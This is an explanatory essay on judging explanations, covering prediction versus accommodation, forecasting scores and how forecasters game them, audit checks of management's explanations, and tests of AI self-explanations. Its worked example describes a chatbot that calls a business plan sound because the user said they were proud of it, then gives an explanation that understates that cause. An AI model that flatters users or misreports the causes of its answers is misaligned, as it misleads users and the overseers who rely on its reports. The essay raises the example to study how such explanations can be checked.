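Predictions don't protect researchers from fooling themselves either. One danger of accommodation is that someone who tests 20 unrelated ideas at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false success, and may then pretend to have expected it. But a researcher who starts with a prediction can also skew the data towards it. In one survey of social and personality psychologists that Syrjänen cites, 66% admitted that they had at least once looked at their results before deciding to collect more data, and 58% that they had dropped data after checking how this would affect the results.

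Kevin Murphy and Herman Aguinis simulated how much researchers' misbehaviour inflates estimates of an effect. With a true effect of 0.20 and 40% of researchers misbehaving, selecting favourable results for an existing hypothesis raised the average estimate to 0.258 in small samples. Searching for a hypothesis that fits the results raised it to 0.264. The gap became large only when 80% misbehaved and could search a whole field for effects, which raised the estimates to 0.316 and 0.417 respectively.

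Journals can create the same problem if they publish only successful predictions. Syrjänen cites an estimate that 9% of the effects social psychologists test are real. Suppose experiments detect 80% of real effects and wrongly confirm 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 predictions, 72 true ones and about 46 false ones would be confirmed, so nearly four in ten published successes would be wrong.

Syrjänen makes an exception for models too complicated for anyone to see why they work. Climate scientists adjust uncertain numbers in their models to match past records. A good match may mean that the model has the physics right, or that its errors happen to cancel. Matching records that the scientists didn't use for tuning is then some evidence for the model, though Syrjänen thinks it is weak. Syrjänen recommends judging a theory by qualities such as the truth, specificity and scope of its predictions,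 rather than by their novelty.

Douglas and Magnus (2013) argue in *State of the field* that prediction is valuable because scientists never have complete information. They imagine a scientist who secretly collects evidence, fits a theory to it, and then publicly "predicts" the result of repeating the experiment. Most people would think she had cheated, which makes sense only if a real prediction would have given the theory more support. Repeating the experiment tests whether the result is stable, but not whether the theory holds beyond the evidence it was fitted to.

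Douglas and Magnus defend what they call pluralist instrumental predictivism, which treats successful prediction as a useful sign of several different things. When scientists infer a pattern from measurements, success suggests that they haven't overfitted. Success gives them other kinds of reassurance when they move from a pattern to a theory, or from a theory to a framework of background assumptions. Hitchcock and Sober's criterion helps only with inferring a pattern from measurements.

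The two positions are closer than they look. Syrjänen accepts that prediction helps when judges can't inspect the theory, and Douglas and Magnus think judges can never fully inspect it. They disagree about how often the missing information matters, and Syrjänen admits there isn't enough evidence to settle this for particular fields.

Dellsén even finds an advantage in accommodation. A scientist with a prediction at stake has a motive to invent or distort data, while one who can still change the theory doesn't need to. Suppose a theory would be 80% probable if the reported data were accurate and 30% probable otherwise. A reader who is 99% sure of the data should give the theory a probability of 79.5%, and one who is only 95% sure should give it 77.5%. The difference is small in this example, and Dellsén accepts that prediction may have separate advantages that outweigh it.

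Publicly registering a prediction in advance may be less useful than it seems. Rubin (2025) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* that preregistration doesn't help readers judge how demanding a test was by Popper's standards. Rubin argues that it doesn't help by Mayo's standards either if researchers can depart from their plans.

### What lay people think

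Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, gave 101 people a story about a patient and two doctors. One doctor hears the symptoms, diagnoses a made-up disease called Ebrosis, and correctly predicts that tests 2, 7 and 11 out of a routine set of 20 will be positive. The other hears the same symptoms and diagnoses a different made-up disease, Morinus, after seeing the test results.

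On average, participants rated the predicting doctor as more reliable. They also rated that doctor's diagnosis as more probable, but this difference was statistically significant on only one of two tests. When participants explained their probability ratings, 29 favoured the prediction, 13 favoured the diagnosis made after the results, and 59 had no preference.

Their reasons resembled the philosophers' arguments. Many who favoured the prediction thought it showed knowledge or experience, as Maher would argue. Most with no preference said both doctors had the same evidence, which is close to Mill's view. Some who preferred the other doctor thought it safer to wait for the facts, or worried that the predicting doctor was looking for confirmation.

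Someone choosing three tests out of 20 at random would pick the right three only once in 1,140 tries, so the prediction was better evidence of the doctor's skill than most participants recognised. But the study used a single story about invented diseases, and the participants didn't know how closely either disease matched the symptoms.

### What to keep from the explainer

An explainer has to know the event being explained, and usually a lot of background. But the explainer shouldn't know the outcomes that a judge will use to test the explanation, because they could be copied into it, as the reciter did with the 99 tosses.

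Anyone who chooses between explanations shouldn't see the outcomes used for the final test either. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 worthless explanations on ten yes-or-no cases, and each explanation has an even chance of being right on each case. There is about a 62% chance that at least one will get all ten right. If the developer keeps that one, its perfect score is almost no evidence that it is any good, even if its author never saw the cases. The developer needs to test it on cases that played no part in the choice. The same applies to tests of AI models.

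Withholding facts from the explainer adds nothing if the explanation has no bearing on them. An Adlerian who hadn't heard whether the man drowned the child or saved it could give the same explanation either way. Withholding facts adds little if the new cases continue an obvious pattern, as with Lange's alternating coin. It is unnecessary if the judge can see that the explainer had little freedom to adjust the explanation, as with the urn, where the draws and a fixed method of estimation determined the answer.

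In the business-plan example, suppose the explainer wrote "You said you were proud of it" only after seeing that the chatbot called the plan sound much less often without the user's remark. This hardly weakens the claim that the remark affected this verdict, because the experiment changed only the remark. But someone might take the explanation to mean that the chatbot goes along with whatever users seem to feel. To test that broader claim, they would need answers the explainer hadn't seen, such as the chatbot's verdicts when the user says the plan is embarrassing.

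## Forecasting: scoring predictions and the reasons given for them

Forecasting tournaments ask people for the probability of a future event, such as a missile launch before a certain date, and often for their reasons as well. Forecasters can't have copied the outcome, because nobody knows it yet. When the date arrives, the organisers can score the probability with a simple formula, but the reasons are harder to score.

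### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The most common formula comes from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts by Glenn Brier. If *p* is the probability a forecaster gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the Brier score is

(*p* − *y*)².

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squares for "yes" and "no", which doubles these numbers.)

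The logarithmic score is −log₂ of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened, which is the number of bits needed to report the outcome using an ideal code based on the forecast. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 10% chance and another gave it 1%, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are 3.3 and 6.6 bits. A forecaster who gave the event a 0% chance would get an infinite logarithmic score.

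Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect the best score if they report what they really believe. For the Brier score, suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster can't change *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term is zero if *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the lowest expected score by being honest.

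For example, suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain.

| Reported chance | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 bits | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.88 bits | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.10 bits | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

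The last column shows what happens if the organisers use the distance between *p* and *y* without squaring it. The forecaster would then do best by claiming to be certain of rain.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A proper score gives forecasters a reason to report their probabilities honestly, but it doesn't test how they arrived at them. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues quote two answers to a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. If both had said 20%, they would have received the same score, regardless of whose reason was better.

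Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, note that a forecaster may understand what drives events and still get a particular forecast wrong. Even when a 70% forecast is perfectly justified, the event will fail to happen about three times in ten.

### Scoring reasons by their text

Karvetski and colleagues looked for habits of reasoning that accurate forecasters share. One was the use of comparison classes, sets of similar past cases that show how often something happens. The second forecaster's remark about 2017 is a simple example. Another was dialectical complexity, or how much the writer grapples with conflicting views. A writer who gives many reasons for only one side scores low on this.

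The researchers trained a program to recognise comparison classes and used an existing one to rate complexity. They first applied both programs to 27,507 rationales by 485 online workers in a 2019 tournament. Forecasters' accuracy correlated more strongly with dialectical complexity (0.20) and the use of comparison classes (0.18) than with the length of their rationales (0.12).

The links were stronger in 69,263 rationales from the Good Judgment Project, a series of tournaments that ended in 2015 and gave the most accurate 2% of forecasters the title "superforecaster". The correlations with accuracy were 0.28 for dialectical complexity and 0.32 for comparison classes. Even a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy between forecasters.

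In the project's last year, forecasters also ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. These ticks predicted accuracy less well (a correlation of 0.15) than the program's analysis of their written rationales did (0.33).

These results compare forecasters' averages, so they help more with choosing whom to trust than with judging a particular explanation. In *Improving geopolitical forecasts with 100 brains and one computer*, Shinitzky, Shemesh and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict whether individual forecasts would be accurate, using data from 1,530 forecasts with written rationales. The model performed very well on held-out forecasts, but it also used the forecasters' psychological traits and ratings from their peers, so its success doesn't measure the value of the rationales alone.

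Text scores also can't show whether the stated reason led to the forecast. Someone could choose 20% by instinct, then look up how often North Korea launches missiles and add that to the rationale.

### Scoring reasons by whether they help other people

Karger and colleagues propose scoring a rationale by how much it improves its readers' forecasts. Each reader gives a probability *p*, reads the rationale, and changes the probability by Δ. Once the outcome is known, the rationale's score is the average across readers of

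(*p* − *y*)² − (*p* + Δ − *y*)².

A rationale's score is the reader's Brier score before reading it minus their score after, so a positive number means that the rationale helped. Suppose one reader moves from 40% to 60% and another from 70% to 60%, and the event happens. The first reader's score improves by 0.20 and the second's worsens by 0.07, for an average gain of 0.065. If the event hadn't happened, the same rationale would have scored −0.035, so a fair judgement needs many questions. AI researchers similarly score a model's explanation by how much it helps a simulator predict the model's behaviour.

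The rule also discourages exaggeration. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects the best score if readers end up at 70%, for the same reason that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected Brier score. A rationale that pushed readers to 90% would be more persuasive but have a lower expected score.

However, readers may move towards 70% simply because a famous forecaster said so. To find out whether the reasons helped, organisers would have to give some readers only the number and others the number with the reasons.

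### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, disease and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says the tournament was designed to encourage both accurate forecasts and persuasive rationales that would make other people's forecasts more accurate.

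The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own. Then superforecasters and experts worked in separate teams. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team saw another team's forecasts. At every stage participants could revise their probabilities, and the organisers asked for reasons.

Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) explains how the organisers paid forecasters. They set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on how accurate short-run forecasts were under a proper scoring rule. They couldn't do this for questions about 2100, so they paid people to predict what superforecasters and experts would say. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people paid to predict superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid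 for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than people with neither incentive.

Prizes for rationales went to the people whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. This differs from the formula above because teammates voted without knowing the outcomes. The votes measured whether people thought an explanation had helped them, so the prizes depended on a form of approval.

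Four months of discussion changed few minds. The typical AI expert began with a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and ended with 3%. The typical superforecaster went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, the institute's research director, puts little weight on even this change, because AI news during the tournament might have caused it and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out.

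In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side changed the other's views much. They suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when the result was unlikely to embarrass them. Consistent with this, those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

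Other explanations are less flattering to the tournament. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said they often waited more than a week for replies and forgot the subject in the meantime.

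More time might not have helped much. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. According to Karger, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and mostly came to understand each other's arguments, but they hardly converged.

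### The 2025 check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
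| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad question, these probabilities give logarithmic penalties of 3.5 bits for the experts and 5.4 bits for the superforecasters. A forecast of 50% would have received a penalty of one bit.

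The experts did worse than the superforecasters on some other subjects. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

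Superforecasters would have done better on the AI questions if they had moved towards the experts, and experts would have done better on hydrogen if they had moved towards the superforecasters. So an explanation that fails to persuade may still contain something useful. But the tournament can't show which explanations would have helped, because the organisers didn't randomly assign who saw each one.

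The results can't settle the argument about extinction either. Participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, and people who disagreed about those risks often made similar short-run forecasts. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen, so forecasters had little chance to show that they understood the causes.

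Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasts were less accurate for Cybench, a cybersecurity test on which models scored 82% instead of the expected 62%.

### Numbers without reasons

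Published forecasts often come without reasons a reader can use. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says a policymaker will find it hard to rely on a "black box number" from strangers recruited online. An analyst's account of the important causes is easier to act on, even if the number is more accurate.

A usable rationale would list the facts it relies on and their sources, and show how the forecaster got from them to a probability. Readers could then replace a fact they disputed and see how much the forecast changed. Comments on forecasting sites rarely go this far, partly because tournament organisers need dozens of questions to tell skill from luck. A competitor with a spare hour will therefore usually gain more by improving another forecast than by explaining the last one.

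### How forecasters game the scores

A forecaster can get a good Brier score by choosing easy questions. An honest forecaster who is 95% sure expects a score of about 0.05, and one who is 60% sure expects 0.24, however skilled they are. Waiting also improves scores, because most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. Organisers can correct for difficulty by comparing each score with other people's scores on the same question.

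One way to discourage waiting is to fill in the group's average forecast for any days a late starter missed. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that latecomers still benefit, because the group's average usually improves over time too. They recommend also giving later errors more weight, since later forecasts should be easier.

Vague wording lets forecasters claim success after almost any outcome. Someone who says that tensions in a region will probably rise can count almost any bad news as confirmation. Organisers prevent this by fixing a date, a threshold and a source in advance. One 2019 question was whether a named humanitarian database would record more than 3,500 Ebola cases from a particular outbreak before 1 October. The persuasion tournament's organisers spent about six months on definitions and wrote about three pages on what counts as an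 AI-caused catastrophe. They still could not define some concepts precisely. For artificial general intelligence, they asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that it existed.

An AI model can't have learned the answers to questions about the future, so the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes forecasting as hard to game. But a model that can see a market price can copy it. *The copier line* examines 527 entries in ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, and finds that 437 scored significantly worse than they would have by repeating the market price the entrants saw.

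Organisers can collect each person's forecast before showing them anyone else's, as in the first stage of the persuasion tournament. They can also subtract the crowd's score on the same question and day from each forecaster's score, as Karvetski and colleagues did for the online workers. Someone who copies the crowd's forecast exactly then scores zero, and the average online worker did slightly worse.

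Contests that reward only the winner encourage extreme forecasts, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose 100 people enter a contest with ten unrelated questions, and each event has a 70% chance of happening. If everyone honestly says 70%, they all tie and each has a 1% chance of winning the draw for the prize. Someone who says 100% every time has a worse expected Brier score (0.30 instead of 0.21) but beats all the others if at least nine of the events happen, which has a probability of about 15%.

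Paying everyone according to their score removes this temptation. If there can be only one prize, organisers can hold a lottery in which entrant *i*'s chance of winning is

(1 + average Brier score of the other entrants − *i*'s own Brier score) / number of entrants.

In the example, always saying 100% would now reduce a person's chance of winning from 1% to 0.91%. The drawback is that luck matters a great deal, and the best forecaster will usually lose.

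Forecasters can also imitate the style of good rationales. If a text score rewards comparison classes and conflicting points of view, a forecaster can raise it by adding a statistic and a few sentences beginning with "however". In one Good Judgment experiment, the organisers told some forecasters that they would be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, not on accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that this made rationales about 21 words longer and raised the program's comparison-class score by about as much as training did, but improved accuracy by only 0.04 standard deviations, less than half the benefit of training.

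Organisers can counter this by continuing to pay for accuracy or for improvements in readers' forecasts, and by using text scores mainly for research. Trained individuals judged on both their rationales and their accuracy were, on average, 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than the mean, while those judged on their rationales alone were exactly average. Each group had only 82 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

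## Financial auditing: checking management's explanations

Company managers have something to gain when they explain their accounts, whereas forecasters usually have nothing to gain from the events they predict. A bonus or a bank loan may depend on the auditor accepting what the managers say. They also prepared the figures and know far more about the business than the auditor does. If the auditor asks why revenue rose, they will nearly always have an answer, and it may well be true.

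The auditor has to judge whether a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates audits of public companies. Under its *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, auditors must not assume that management is honest or that it is dishonest, so they have to test what managers tell them.

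### Predicting a figure before asking about it

One common test is a substantive analytical procedure, in which the auditor predicts a figure in the accounts from other data. The international rules are in the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 520 Analytical Procedures*, or ISA 520, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. The American rules are in the PCAOB's *AS 2305*. Both describe roughly the same steps:

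1. Form an expectation of the figure from reliable data.
2. Decide how large a difference to accept without investigating.
3. Compare the expectation with the recorded figure.
4. If the gap is too large, ask management about it.
5. Check management's answer against other evidence.

Auditors can predict a figure best when it depends on a few things they can verify. Under ISA 520, an auditor can predict the rent from an apartment building using the number of flats, the rents and the vacancy rate, and this prediction can be persuasive enough to replace checks of individual payments. Advertising spending is harder to predict because managers can postpone it.

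The PCAOB also wants auditors to understand why two sets of data should be related, since data can appear to be related when they aren't. It matters whether the data behind the expectation came from people independent of those responsible for the figure.

The two standards differ slightly on the last step. ISA 520 requires auditors to obtain evidence relevant to management's answer, while the PCAOB says they should "ordinarily" corroborate it. If nobody can explain the gap, both standards call for further work, and American auditors should also consider that the gap may indicate a higher risk of misstatement.

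### A hotel's revenue

In an invented example, an auditor is checking the room revenue of a hotel with 200 rooms. Housekeeping staff, who have no part in preparing the accounts, recorded that guests occupied 70% of the rooms on an average night. Last year's audited accounts give an average rate of $120. The expected revenue is

200 × 365 × 0.70 × $120 = $6,132,000,

or about $6.13 million. The auditor decides to accept a difference of up to $200,000. An error of one percentage point in the occupancy figure would change the expectation by $87,600, and an error of $1 in the rate would change it by $51,100, so the expectation has to be fairly precise for this limit to make sense.

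The accounts show $6.9 million, which is $768,000 more than expected. Management says that rates rose after a refurbishment.

This sounds reasonable, but it would sound equally reasonable for a gap of any size. The auditor can make it testable by working out the rate it implies. The hotel sold 51,100 room-nights (200 × 365 × 0.70), so the average rate must have been

$6,900,000 / 51,100 = $135.03,

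which is 12.5% higher than last year. The details of the refurbishment could make the claim more demanding. If the new rates began on 1 July and the hotel was equally busy in both halves of the year, guests must have paid about $150 a night from July onwards. If the builders closed 50 rooms for 90 days, and the 70% applies only to rooms that were open, the hotel sold just 47,950 room-nights. The average for the year would then have to be about $144.

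| Record | What it should show if management is right | What would count against management |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of guests' bills, matched to card payments | An average of about $135 a night | An average near $120 |
| Builders' invoices and completion date | Work finished before rates rose | Rates rose first, or there was little work |
| Monthly revenue by room | A rise mostly in the refurbished rooms | The same rise in every room |
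| Statements obtained from the bank | Deposits that fit $6.9 million, allowing for unpaid bills | Deposits closer to $6.1 million |

Suppose the bills average $128. Management is right that rates rose, but the increase brings expected revenue only to $6.54 million, leaving a gap of about $359,000, which is still over the limit. Bell and Wright (1997), in *When Judgment Counts*, recommend checking whether an explanation accounts for the size of the discrepancy. They report that many auditors who settle on a wrong explanation could easily have ruled it out this way.

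The auditor should consider other explanations too. The occupancy figure could be wrong, since the hotel would also have taken in $6.9 million at $120 a night if it had been 78.8% full. Or someone could have recorded bookings for guests who never came.

### Looking back at earlier estimates

Management explains the gap after seeing the figures, so its explanation is an accommodation. But accounts also contain predictions, such as the hotel's estimate of how much of its customers' debt it will never collect. A low estimate raises this year's reported profit.

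The international standard on estimates, ISA 540, requires auditors to review how earlier estimates turned out. In a look-back review of the hotel, an auditor might find that management expected to lose $80,000, $90,000, $85,000 and $95,000 in the last four years, and that the actual losses were $110,000, $125,000, $105,000 and $135,000. All four estimates were too low, which would happen one time in 16 if errors in either direction were equally likely. This is a reason for suspicion but not proof of bias. Total losses were about 36% higher than estimated, so if management now expects to lose $100,000, the auditor has grounds to ask why the estimate shouldn't be about $136,000.

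An honest estimate can turn out to be wrong. A large travel agency might have gone bankrupt without warning, for example, so the auditor should judge the estimate by what management could have known at the time. Management can also be biased even if its errors average zero. Managers who want profits to look steady could underestimate in bad years and overestimate in good ones. The auditor would notice this only by checking whether each error moved profit in the direction management needed that year.

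American auditors can use the same kind of review when they suspect manipulation. The PCAOB suggests assessing current judgements by looking at similar ones from earlier periods. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) includes a review, due by the end of 2026, of how well the revised ISA 540 has worked.

### How auditors treat explanations

Bell and Wright warn that hearing management's explanation can make it harder for an auditor to think of other causes. If the explanation is plausible but wrong, the auditor may run out of time testing it and never reach the right one. They advise auditors to come up with their own explanations before hearing management's. But Thibodeau, Rose and colleagues (2019), in *Analytical Procedures*, cite research outside accounting which suggests that generating many explanations can make biases worse.

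Seeing the client's figure too early can have a similar effect. Pike, Curtis and Chui (2013), in *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance*, gave a case to 59 senior auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. In the case, a manufacturer had recorded a gross profit of $20.0 million, which was $1 million too high. The auditors used earlier years' accounts and background information to estimate the profit. Before making their estimates, 31 of them, chosen at random, also saw the current figures, and the other 28 did not.

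Everyone then saw the recorded profit, five possible causes of the rise, and the results of an audit check on each cause. Two of the causes were innocent, such as cheaper raw materials, and three were accounting errors. The true cause was that the company had failed to update the standard costs in its accounts to match its actual costs. Only 12.9% of the auditors who had seen the figures early picked this cause, compared with 53.6% of the others. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

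The second group did better even though its estimates were slightly less accurate. The correct profit was about $19.0 million. Auditors who had seen the recorded figure expected $19.7 million on average, and those who had not seen it expected $18.1 million. The groups differed more in how they judged the possible causes, with the second group more open to the possibility of an error. On a ten-point scale of likelihood, the first group rated innocent causes 6.6 on average and errors 4.7, while the second group rated them 5.8 and 5.2.

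Those innocent causes were plausible and false, like the explanations a dishonest manager might offer. But the auditors believed that competent audit staff had suggested them, so the experiment doesn't show how the auditors would have reacted to the same explanations from management.

Steven Glover, James Jiambalvo and Jane Kennedy tested explanations from management by asking 67 practising auditors to plan the audit of an imaginary company after an unexpected change in its figures (Journal of Accountancy, *Research Summary 6*, 2001). They gave some auditors extensive evidence for management's explanation and others very little. They also varied whether management had an explicit incentive to misstate the results.

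Auditors who have little evidence for an explanation are supposed to plan more testing. Only 25% of these auditors planned more testing when management had no explicit incentive to misstate, and even when it had one, 56% did. Each group had only about 17 auditors, so the percentages are rough. They also measure whether auditors planned enough testing, which isn't quite the same as whether they believed a false explanation.

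Auditors' trust in an explanation or analysis seems to depend on who supplied it. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Biases Jeopardize Audit Quality*, auditors accept an explanation more readily from someone who seems expert or trustworthy, and may be more vulnerable to this when the client's business is complex. They may also question a colleague's work less than their own. In an experiment described in AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, 54% of auditors who had built a data analysis followed up a sign of fraud, compared with 26% of those who had inherited one.

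### Inspections and changes to the rules

Inspectors have also found failures at the early steps. *Chair Williams' Statement on Proposal To Replace Standard on Substantive Analytical Procedures* reported in June 2024 that some auditors formed expectations too imprecise to be useful. Others never decided how large a difference would need investigating, so almost any gap could pass. *Detecting Fraud with Analytical Procedures*, guidance from ASCPA, a US state society of accountants, lists failing to corroborate management's explanations as a common deficiency.

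Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, was introducing a replacement for AS 2305, which had not changed significantly since 1989 (PCAOB, 2024). The proposal would have required auditors to determine whether a large difference was a misstatement, but it never came into force. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reported in May that the PCAOB's new leaders had dropped nearly all its pending projects. As of November 2026, the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists no project on analytical procedures, so the old wording still applies.

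The international rules are still under revision. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) invites comments on a new ISA 520 until 15 December 2026. According to the AUASB's summary for Australian auditors, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an auditor's expectation would have to be precise enough to detect a misstatement. Auditors could accept a difference no larger than "performance materiality", an amount they set below the level that would matter to readers of the accounts, to leave room for errors they miss. They would have to investigate any larger difference until they knew whether there was a misstatement. The IAASB aims to finish in late 2027, and the new rules would take effect about 18 months later.

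### How managers can game the test

A manager who knows how the auditor will form the expectation can falsify the accounts to match it. If the hotel really earned $6.13 million, its managers could add $180,000 of fake bookings and stay within the $200,000 limit. The PCAOB warns that managers can override a company's controls and create artificial relationships in its accounts. Analytical procedures alone are therefore poorly suited to detecting fraud.

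Companies may also aim to match last year's figures. Bell and Wright note that a client may want to show investors stable growth, and that an auditor who starts from the client's figures could miss a change that should have happened. If a hotel's revenue stayed the same after a rival opened next door, the auditor would need an explanation for the lack of change. *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, a 2004 paper, investigates whether auditors rely too much on weak tests when the results are favourable.

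One safeguard is to break the figures down. An extra $180,000 is only 3% of the hotel's annual revenue, but if the managers recorded it all in December, that month's revenue would be 35% above the monthly average. The PCAOB suggests comparing figures by month, location or line of business where there is a risk of fraud, and making some checks without warning, which managers can't easily prepare for.

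Managers can also give an explanation that is too vague to check, such as "demand was strong," which doesn't imply any particular rate or occupancy. The auditor can ask for an amount and treat the gap as unexplained if management can't give one. That leads to more testing, so being vague no longer helps management.

Checking an explanation is hardest when management controls the evidence as well, which it often does. Management can alter documents, and auditors are not trained to authenticate them and rarely try to. The PCAOB notes that several people inside a company may give the auditor the same misleading explanation of an unexpected result. Asking a second manager therefore adds little if the two have already spoken.

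Evidence from outside the company is harder to fake, although a customer or supplier could be part of the fraud. Some figures inside the company are also harder to manipulate than others. An older PCAOB standard directed auditors to look for income that didn't fit the trend in cash from operations. A hotel that invents bookings, for example, receives no cash for them. According to the IAASB's *ISA 240 Revised Fraud Fact Sheet* (2025), auditors must also design their tests without favouring evidence that supports management or evidence that contradicts it.

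These safeguards take time and money, and auditors don't welcome all of them. The 2024 American proposal would have capped the accepted difference and required more use of outside information. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, asked the regulator in its *Comment Letter* (2024) to remove the cap and an obligation to examine external information. It also stressed the importance of auditors' professional judgement.

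### What carries over to AI

Someone checking an AI's self-explanation can ask, as auditors do, how much of a change the stated cause explains. In the business-plan example, the chatbot might have said that the user's pride influenced it "slightly". Pride was a real cause, but most of the favourable verdicts disappeared without the user's remark about it, so a slight influence would leave most of the change unexplained. The checker can also write down their own expectation before reading the model's account, as the more successful auditors did.

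A developer could also do a look-back review of a model by keeping its earlier explanations and comparing them with its later behaviour, to see whether the errors tend to make the model look better than it is. The record might stop being a good guide after retraining, just as a hotel's record might after a change of management.

Other parts of auditing depend on things a model lacks. Managers usually know whether they raised their prices, but it is unclear how much information a model has about what causes its answers. A manager who lies to an auditor also risks losing a job or going to prison. Looking for a motive could miss a model's false explanation, because the model may have no intention to deceive.

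Auditors are also judging the revenue figure itself, so they could accept it even if management gave the wrong cause. Suppose the hotel's rates did average $135, but because a competitor closed and not because of the refurbishment. Management's explanation would be wrong, but the revenue figure would still be right. A self-explanation is meant to identify the cause, so the same mistake would make it fail.

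Causes are easier to test in a model than in a business. Anyone with access to the chatbot can delete the remark about pride and ask again to see whether the answer changes, whereas an auditor can't rerun the hotel's year without the refurbishment and has to rely on invoices, bills and bank statements.

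## Measuring whether an AI's self-explanation helps predict it

Because a model is easy to rerun, researchers can score its self-explanation by how much it improves a reader's predictions of the model's behavior. They use this method to measure counterfactual simulatability. Karger and colleagues proposed a similar way to score forecasters' rationales.

### How the test works

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
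2. The researchers change the question.
3. A simulator, which can be a person or another model, sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicts the new answer.
4. The simulator reads the explanation and predicts again.
5. The researchers run the model on the changed question and check both predictions.

In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both judged that a saleswoman in an entry-level job would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2 gave her short time there as the main reason, while Sonnet 4.5 cited her low pay and junior position for someone with her age and degree. The researchers then changed her profile to give her a higher degree and more years at the company. Someone who believed the explanations would expect GPT-5.2 to change its answer and Sonnet 4.5 to keep it, and both did. All five simulators predicted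 correctly when given the model's own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) traces the idea to Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who proposed in 2017 that a good explanation should help people predict a model's output. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested people's predictions before and after they saw explanations. Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to large language models in 2023, and used language models to write changed versions of the original questions. They measured only the accuracy of predictions made with the explanation, so they couldn't tell how much the explanation had improved it.

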